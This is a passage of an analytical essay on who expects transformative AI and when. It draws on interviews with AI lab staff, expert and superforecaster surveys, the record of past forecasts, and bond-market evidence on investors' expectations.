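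Members also compare their estimates of when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, a probability nicknamed "p(doom)". The habit has spread, and Hendrix recalls Senator Chuck Schumer asking everyone at a forum in Washington for theirs. A number makes a vague fear easier to challenge. But people who think the question has no meaningful answer have no number to offer, so the practice may favour those who already accept its premise. People can also copy a number from someone they admire. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others.

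The belief is part of ordinary life for people who share it with their friends, housemates and colleagues. Sun's interviewer at 80,000 Hours described people who live together, read the same books, go to the same parties and use the same jargon. Sun agreed that this insularity helps explain why they misjudge the public. For example, her acquaintances look forward to endless leisure paid for by a universal basic income and do not realise that most Americans want to work.

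Researchers worried about existential risk have also built their own intellectual ecosystem, separate from academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they avoided academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths. The community has to find its own recruits, and *Now What?*, a post on LessWrong, calls the usual case for recruiting a "pyramid scheme argument". A member who recruits two people like himself seems to have multiplied his impact, but if everyone did this, nobody would do the research.

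Belonging to the community is still a poor measure of belief. Ahmed told Hendrix that she kept meeting people in effective altruist clothing who liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. Some computer science professors had accepted Bankman-Fried's money as they would any other grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. In the same discussion, Torres mentioned contacts at DeepMind who work on specific technical problems and are critical of the worldview the company emerged from. Counting all these people as believers would greatly exaggerate how common the belief is.

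### Dissent, criticism and public forecasts

People who do not fit in face social pressure over how they think and what they talk about. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of sketches of the Bay Area community, describes a man called Adrian who got odd looks at parties for bringing up global consciousness and learned to keep quiet about it. He also feels pressure to hide that he thinks by free association, because readers of LessWrong expect a different style of reasoning. Such pressure could also discourage disagreement about AI, but Adrian's case does not prove that it has, because he was not disputing that superintelligence is coming.

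In other circles, believers lose status. Sun told 80,000 Hours that "doomer" is the lowest-status label among venture capitalists and start-up founders, who hear it as an accusation of opposing progress. The label does less harm inside AI companies, where many doomers work. In journalism and policy, colleagues may mock people who take existential risk seriously or treat them as shills for the industry. Social pressure might therefore lead a young reporter in Washington to hide the belief and make an engineer in San Francisco feel awkward for not holding it.

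*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* credits Ahmed and colleagues with identifying a risk of "epistemic monoculture", in which too many people reason in the same way. However, *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews with safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, found more disagreement than outsiders might expect. It also asked the experts what big mistakes their community had made. *What just happened?*, a post by another insider, harshly criticizes alignment researchers for helping the three leading companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety".

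In *aog's Shortform*, a LessWrong contributor defends close-knit groups, arguing that people with a shared framework can develop ideas that outsiders would dismiss too early. The post distinguishes a cluster that wants to pause or stop AI development from one that works on technical safety and includes Anthropic. Both clusters think AI could become extremely powerful, and "monoculture" describes that shared premise much better than it describes their politics.

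Making dated forecasts in public may be the strongest protection against groupthink, because the forecasts are hard to take back and other people can check them later. Ahmed has seen a less open side of the community, though, including forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, long-standing skeptics weigh the forecasters' record. One admits to not wanting "the ego hit" of having been wrong, but maintains there is no clear evidence that the safety movement has changed AI's course for the better. Pride and social ties can make skeptics slow to change their minds too.

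### Why staff keep building

Sun has had the closest access to the people who build the most advanced models. She talked to researchers at the leading companies, some of them friends and others strangers, for about an hour each, off the record. One question was what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them, from libertarians to leftists, said they had no idea, and that they expected AI to displace many workers within a few years.

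She drew on these conversations for an essay in *The New York Times*. In her newsletter, *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026), she reports more than 50 interviews for the essay, but this includes economists and policymakers. She does not count how many people gave each answer, so her account is better evidence of the range of motives inside the companies than of how common each one is.

Sun asked researchers why they were building something they thought might put millions of people out of work, or even kill everyone. The more common answer was that they hoped for an end to disease, very cheap goods and lives free of demeaning work, and thought this worth a painful transition. Many also believed that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did. Sun summed up their attitude as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." Altman had given Musk much the same reason for starting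 OpenAI.

The third motive was the fear of having no money later. Many young people in Silicon Valley talk about a "permanent underclass", the people who will own no share of the AI industry when machines take over most work. Sun considers the phrase partly an edgy joke and says most people do not literally believe it. But she has met many young workers who chose a job at an AI company because of this fear. A doctoral student at Berkeley told her that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and join an AI company.

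Changing careers because of a forecast looks like revealed belief, but high pay could also explain the choice. Some young researchers in San Francisco earn million-dollar salaries, which could attract people who have no worries about AGI. Sun accepts that money explains part of the movement but thinks fear about AGI explains much of its scale. Researchers could test this by checking whether equally well-paid jobs in finance attract the same people, and whether recruits keep their shares or sell them as soon as they can.

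Sun found a similar sense of inevitability in China, where she met teams from most of the important AI and robotics companies. Researchers there defined AGI as their own replacement and talked eagerly about building it. Among the wider public, she saw more resignation than enthusiasm. People assumed that AI was here to stay, that protest was futile under an authoritarian government, and that anyone who refused to use AI would lose out to someone who did. People can evidently come to see AI as unstoppable without contact with Californian futurists.

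A smaller group did not much care whether people stay in charge. At one conference, a man told Sun he worried less about what would happen to humans after AGI than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still running things. Another said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with one another in 1,000 years than in what happened to humans next year. Sun does not think this view is common inside the companies, but says some of the people who hold it are prominent and influential.

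Sun's interviews reveal less about executives. She has talked to some, including at a roundtable on public hostility to AI, and her essay names and quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. But a founder speaking on the record has more reason to be careful than an anonymous engineer. Employees may also be wrong about what their bosses believe. Sun points out that an executive who cares little about safety may pretend to care a great deal, because the best researchers do and might otherwise work elsewhere.

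## Surveys and forecasts: who expects a transformation, and how soon

Sun's interviews could not show how common each belief is inside the AI companies, or whether outsiders share it. To find out, researchers need to ask several groups the same question at about the same time. Most surveys cover a single group, and each defines AGI differently, so differences between their results may be due to the questions as much as to the people surveyed.

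### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records in geopolitical forecasting. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 per cent of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

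In the first three surveys, all in 2025, the experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies had publicly predicted. Amodei had said that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. The median expert thought that white-collar employment would grow by 2 per cent by 2030, and that AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours that year, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024.

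Murphy and colleagues write that the leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. This slightly oversimplifies the leaders' views, because Demis Hassabis had said in August 2025 that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. They also compare survey answers with remarks that leaders chose to make in public, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between what leaders say and what they think.

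The experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. When the institute asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 per cent and another quarter put it below 30 per cent.

Profession explains little of this disagreement. The institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists to each question, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8 per cent) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. If working closely with the technology were the main reason people expected a transformation, industry staff should have expected more change than economists did. But only 20 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel could easily have missed a difference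 between the leading companies and everyone else.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, helped pay for the panel. Many effective altruists expect AGI much sooner than these experts do, so the funding is unlikely to explain the slower forecasts.

### A misreported question

The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid", rather than "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The average expert's answer was 23 per cent. The first LEAP report presented this as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, although the experts had predicted how panellists would vote.

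The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why a panellist's forecast of the vote for "rapid" progress can differ from the probability she gives it. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 20 per cent likely. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 per cent if it is not. Her best estimate of the vote is then (0.2 × 90) + (0.8 × 20) = 34 per cent. A colleague who expects the panel to pick one of the three options at random would answer 33 per cent, whatever he thinks about AI.

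Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some people probably predicted the vote while others gave their own probability of rapid progress, so the average is hard to interpret.

The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose "rapid". In discussions with titotal, the team defended asking about a vote because anyone will be able to check the result in 2030, even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. titotal accepts that the mistake affects one of the 18 questions, but thinks the institute should also have asked for the plain probability. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objects that even the "slow" scenario is ambitious. It includes household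 robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and panellists who expected less had no option to choose.

### What the panel expected in 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI directly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

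The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050, with a one in four chance of it by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

The experts' timeline is conditional. Someone who gave exactly their answers would put the chance of agreed AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), and would not reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. The panel might also take some time to agree that AGI had arrived.

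The panellists also predicted how important AI would be by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of being at level 8, a 24 per cent chance of level 9 and an 11 per cent chance of level 10, the level closest to a Singularity. Together, these figures give AI about a 70 per cent chance of being at least as important as electricity.

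If people base their beliefs on evidence, outsiders should move towards the insiders' view as AI models improve. The panel moved slightly in that direction over nine months. Among people who answered the same question both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast.

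The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a further survey, which ended on 7 July 2026. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent in 2050, compared with about 2 per cent a year recently. The median expert also expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 in that case, ten years more than if progress is slow, but expects people around the world to be hardly any more satisfied with their lives. Growth of 5 per cent would be remarkable for a rich country, but emerging economies as a group grew faster than that in the 2000s. Most of these experts evidently do not think that even rapid AI progress would bring a break in history, although the median expert gave a one in ten chance of growth of 10 per cent or more.

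### How the wording moves the date

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The respondents' median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

The same survey is the clearest example of how much definitions affect forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. That is 69 years after the median date for machines outperforming people at every task, even though jobs consist largely of tasks and such machines should be able to do nearly every job. People can therefore make AI researchers sound excited or doubtful by choosing which date to quote. Even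 with a fixed definition, the question's framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

People may also name an early date for a milestone they consider unimportant. In a LEAP survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would beat a benchmark based on superforecasters' own accuracy. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. The institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them thought a win would mean little, because the test contained many questions on weather, sport and finance and gave AI systems repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down such a win, but it bases its objection on the reasons respondents gave.

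### Safety leaders, foreign policy experts and the public

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk work, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the year by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived was 2033. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent.

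LEAP's experts gave a date 17 years later, and a selection effect is a more likely explanation for most of the gap than the difference in definitions. People who expect AGI in 2080, or who care mainly about the harms of present-day AI, are unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk, and the organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who were already convinced. The summit's definition was in one way harder to meet, because it required AI that could automate more than 90 per cent of all jobs, including physical ones. Several respondents said they would have named an earlier date if only computer work had counted.

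A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has a different selection effect because its 350 respondents were foreign policy experts. It asked them about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that almost 70 per cent expected the leading AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by then. Only 5 per cent thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. The experts were divided on who would be able to build the most advanced systems, with 46 per cent expecting only a few actors and 54 per cent expecting dozens of states and other groups.

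People who study governments and treaties are good judges of how slowly institutions move, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly AI will improve. They could also give the same answers without expecting a Singularity, because they could expect AI companies to become very powerful in the same ordinary way that oil companies did in the twentieth century.

Polls of the public often measure what people want, which is a poor guide to what they expect. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone may want a slowdown because they expect superintelligence in two years,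 or because they have just lost their job to a chatbot.

LEAP's public panel expected less progress than experts in 71 per cent of forecasts. The panel consists mostly of engaged participants from earlier studies, reweighted to match the American population. In the spring of 2026, only 42 per cent of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be good, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters. On when an AI would be able to have experiences, such as feeling pain, however, the public and researchers gave the same timeline. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, and both groups gave 2050 as the median year for a 50 per cent chance.

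The main dates line up as follows, though no two sources used the same question.

| Group | Date of answers | Milestone | Central answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies, in public statements | 2024–2025 | Human-level or superhuman AI | 2026–2029 |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of jobs | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if they do so by 2100 | 2047 |
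| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if they do so by 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

### Who has been right so far

Many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, though forecasts for 2050 cannot. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists tried to predict long-term risks and to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the nearer-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

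The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the comprehension of long texts. Both groups overestimated how quickly climate technology would improve, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

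The superforecasters now consider AGI by 2050 considerably more likely than they did. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 20.5 per cent chance that by 2050 Nick Bostrom would have said that AGI existed. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters thought that most of the panel would probably recognise AGI before 2100 and, if so, would more likely than not do so by 2050. The questions were worded too differently for an exact comparison.

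The LEAP forecasts from 2025 and 2026 also became outdated quickly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares many of them with what happened.

| Forecast | Median answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
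| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Some of these results are less dramatic than they look. LiveCodeBench Pro's hard set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 per cent meant solving five. But when forecasters were wrong, they had nearly always expected slower progress, and their largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis,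 also on the list, followed in November. LEAP's median expert had put the chance of such a result by 2040 at 60 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI skeptic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd has a reason to favour this conclusion, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also judges several of his own forecasts much too slow, including the 7 per cent chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

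Todd's explanation is that progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters could not tell whether the faster trend would last. Many expected a pace between the old and the new. He also thinks he misread benchmark scores. When AI improves steadily, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20, so low scores can climb surprisingly fast.

Company leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that by September had settled five well-known predictions about AI and judged four of them wrong. Three of those four were theirs. Musk had predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei had predicted that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably the boldest,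 and five is a very small sample. It also counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, whereas Todd gives credit for being nearly on time.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in the project's 2025 survey were, as a group, about right on benchmarks, but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. The project is best known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. They have since explained that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, though AI companies have earned much more than in the scenario.

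Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on output or employment by now, and they were right, as Todd agrees. The skeptical experts therefore underestimated AI's capabilities but not, so far, its effects on everyday economic life, and a Singularity requires large changes in both.

Two years of rapid progress is also too short a period to distinguish good judgement from habitual optimism, because someone who always predicts rapid progress will be right whenever it happens. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do their work better. The AI Forecast Ledger lists this prediction as a miss. Company leaders may have understood the trend better than the experts did, or they may be people who would have predicted a breakthrough in any year. A longer record that includes some years in which AI disappoints would help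 to show which.

### The survey that nobody has done

There appears to be no representative survey of when technology billionaires expect AGI. The comparison between leaders and experts therefore relies on a few famous men, nearly all of whom run AI companies and often talk about AI. A billionaire who made a fortune outside AI and thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to give an interview about it, and nobody knows how many such billionaires there are.

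Employees' views are better documented, though not by a survey either. In July 2026, 1,171 people at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. It says the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The number of signatures doesn't show what share of staff agree, because employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the text.

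Even the people who signed seem to expect different things. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the leading companies were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger wrote only that if AI proves as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. A transformation comparable to electricity is level 8 on Silver's scale, the level LEAP's experts rated most probable.

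An anonymous survey of founders and investors using LEAP's questions would fill much of the gap. Researchers could then check whether the richest founders are more confident than their own engineers, as the wealth explanation predicts, and whether leaders give later dates anonymously than in public, as the fundraising explanation predicts. But getting answers would be difficult, as Brockmann and colleagues found.

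## Evidence from investment and market prices

Founders and investors who won't answer a survey still have to decide where to put their money, and economists can try to infer their beliefs from those decisions. Beliefs inferred this way are harder to fake than interview answers because being wrong costs money, but the same action can fit several beliefs, as with Anthropic's decision to go public.

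Financial markets provide the most data. A bond's price reflects the views of everyone who trades it, weighted by the money behind each view, so it is evidence of what investors in general believe. The technology elite's views are more likely to show in what their companies build and how they use their fortunes.

### Why a Singularity should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, are a guide to when investors expect transformative AI. People save less if they expect to be much richer in future, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. They also save less if they expect to be dead. When people want to save less, borrowers have to offer them higher rates, so real rates should rise if investors expect AI to bring either outcome.

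Suppose a woman lends a dollar for a year at a real rate r instead of spending it. She will get back 1 + r, but she discounts it because she is impatient, because humanity may not survive the year, and because a dollar will add less to her well-being if she is richer by then. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is her consumption and γ is her risk aversion. If γ is 2, doubling her consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. She is indifferent between lending and spending when

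1 = (1 + r) × (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) × (1 + g)^(−γ)

where ρ is her impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the growth of her consumption. When interest and growth compound continuously, this simplifies to

r = ρ + δ + γg

With impatience of 1 per cent, risk aversion (γ) of 2, expected growth of 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 1 + (2 × 2) = 5 per cent. If people expect growth of 10 per cent instead, the rate is 21 per cent. If they expect growth of 2 per cent but also a 5 per cent risk of extinction each year, it is 10 per cent. Chow and colleagues use a γ of 1 in their example, so growth of 1 per cent gives a rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent, their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31 per cent.

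Share prices are less useful for this purpose, because prosperity might raise them while extinction would make them worthless. But interest rates cannot show which outcome investors expect, because those who expect prosperity and those who expect extinction both have reason to sell their bonds.

Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, because people who do not know whether they will be rich or poor save more as a precaution. In a simple version of the model, the reduction is γ²/2 times the variance of growth, or 2 percentage points when γ is 2 and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. Growth would not raise rates at all if people cared only about how they compare with their neighbours, or if AI kept inventing new goods that made an extra dollar as valuable as ever. Even then, fear of extinction would raise rates.

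Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Long-term real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected more growth. But the forecasters were predicting ordinary growth, so applying the pattern to a Singularity means extrapolating far beyond the data.

### What interest rates can rule out

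In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. Halperin took a similar view in a March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 or 25 years, but far below what he would expect if markets believed what people in San Francisco believe about AI.

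That rate is good evidence against near certainty, but weaker evidence against a substantial chance. Suppose investors think there is a 50 per cent chance that, well before a 30-year bond matures, AI will either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that the repayment means nothing to them. They would then pay roughly half as much for the bond as they otherwise would, which adds only about 2.3 percentage points to its yearly return. Nobody knows what the rate would be without AI precisely enough to detect such a belief in a rate of 2.75 per cent.

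Real rates have risen since Halperin spoke. The 10-year real rate was 2.92 per cent on 16 November, up from 2.63 per cent ten days earlier (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). Chinn (2026) had already shown in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in 10-year rates since February was in real rates, not expected inflation.

Growing belief in a Singularity could produce a rise like this, but so could other, more ordinary causes. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reported in August that AI companies and governments were both selling more bonds. Heavy borrowing by AI companies can raise rates even if lenders expect nothing unusual. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) blames government deficits instead. Long-term rates barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early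 November, and he argues that they should have dropped if the AI boom had been holding them up.

A single week is limited evidence, and the previous month had gone differently. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that rates tumbled in October as AI shares sold off, before fears of Federal Reserve action pushed them up again. But it attributes the October fall to investors rushing into safe bonds. They do this in most stock market scares, so the fall is not clear evidence that they had changed their minds about AI.

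### Thirty model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measure how bond yields change when AI companies release new models, which avoids the problem of the unknown baseline. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it today and holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

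Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US Treasury bonds fell around the releases of impressive new AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if the prospect of transformative AI raises interest rates. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot explain the whole change.

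Yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often chance would produce a fall this large. They drew sets of random dates 5,000 times, matching the number of real releases in each year, and measured the changes in yields around them. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4 per cent of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For a window of 30 days, the figure was 13 per cent, which most researchers would not count as significant.

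This test assumes that release dates within a year are effectively random, but a company may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. In a second test, Andrews and Farboodi therefore kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The probabilities rose to 8 and 15 per cent.

Andrews and Farboodi found stronger results when they separated good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts on the public site Metaculus of when "general" AI would arrive. Forecasters moved their median date earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17, and the random-date test gave a probability of less than 1 per cent for the shorter window and 4 per cent for the longer one. Around the other 13, the changes were small enough to be chance. The direction of the result stayed the same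 when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases. This matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which also affected bonds.

Yields did not rise after the disappointing releases, though they might be expected to if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were mildly encouraging. On a separate Metaculus question, the average forecast probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

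Some details fit an AI explanation less well. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outside experts see some models early, but that may not explain the timing, because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did. Neither the S&P 500 share index nor Nvidia's shares moved very differently from usual around releases. If a new model changed what investors expect of the whole economy, it would probably also change what they expect of Nvidia, which sells the chips.

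### Why good news might lower yields

In the simple model behind the formula, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes are less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have cut either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 percentage points.

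Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to a fall of almost 3 percentage points in the yearly chance of a Singularity or extinction. That chance must therefore have started at 3 per cent or more, which amounts to about 60 per cent over 30 years. Few bond traders can have thought it was that high in November 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. Andrews and Farboodi also find their estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

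Their interpretation has become more cautious. The first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), studied 15 release events from 2023 and 2024 and suggested that new models may have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, an article for the general public published in October 2025, said that bond investors seemed unconvinced that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth. By July 2026 they said only that investors appear to take economy-wide effects seriously, and that the data cannot show whether those investors expect faster or slower growth. The falls in yields were much the same as before, but other economists had found ways that optimism about growth could also lower yields.

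AI could make the economy richer but most bondholders poorer. Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a case in which the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages expect to lose income, so they save more in safe bonds, which pushes interest rates down. Under his main assumptions, the interest rate on these bonds falls to near zero even though economic growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent.

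*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), published a year earlier by the same economist, reaches the opposite result. In its model, AI takes over all work when it arrives, and the wages for that work go to households in proportion to the capital they own at that moment. Households therefore want to own capital, and because bonds do not count towards their share, bonds have to pay much more to attract buyers. One-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent. The two models' different assumptions about who gains from AI, and how, are enough to reverse the effect on interest rates.

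*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026) offers a more optimistic explanation, which doesn't require anyone to expect to become poorer. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, AI makes wealthy households richer, and they save a larger share of their money than other people do. The extra savings push interest rates down, which helps support high share prices and more investment in AI.

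*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that AI could make the US government a safer borrower. When growth slows, the government loses a lot of tax revenue, but its mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar lost. Faster growth should therefore improve its finances considerably. Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion. The effect depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue rather than cutting taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

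If this were the main explanation, the price of insurance against a US government default should fall when a good model comes out. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price, which counts against the theory but does not refute it, because investors may worry more about inflation or higher taxes on bonds than about outright default.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about the original study, in which almost all the models were closed, meaning that their makers keep the inner workings private. Björkegren examined 47 models, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

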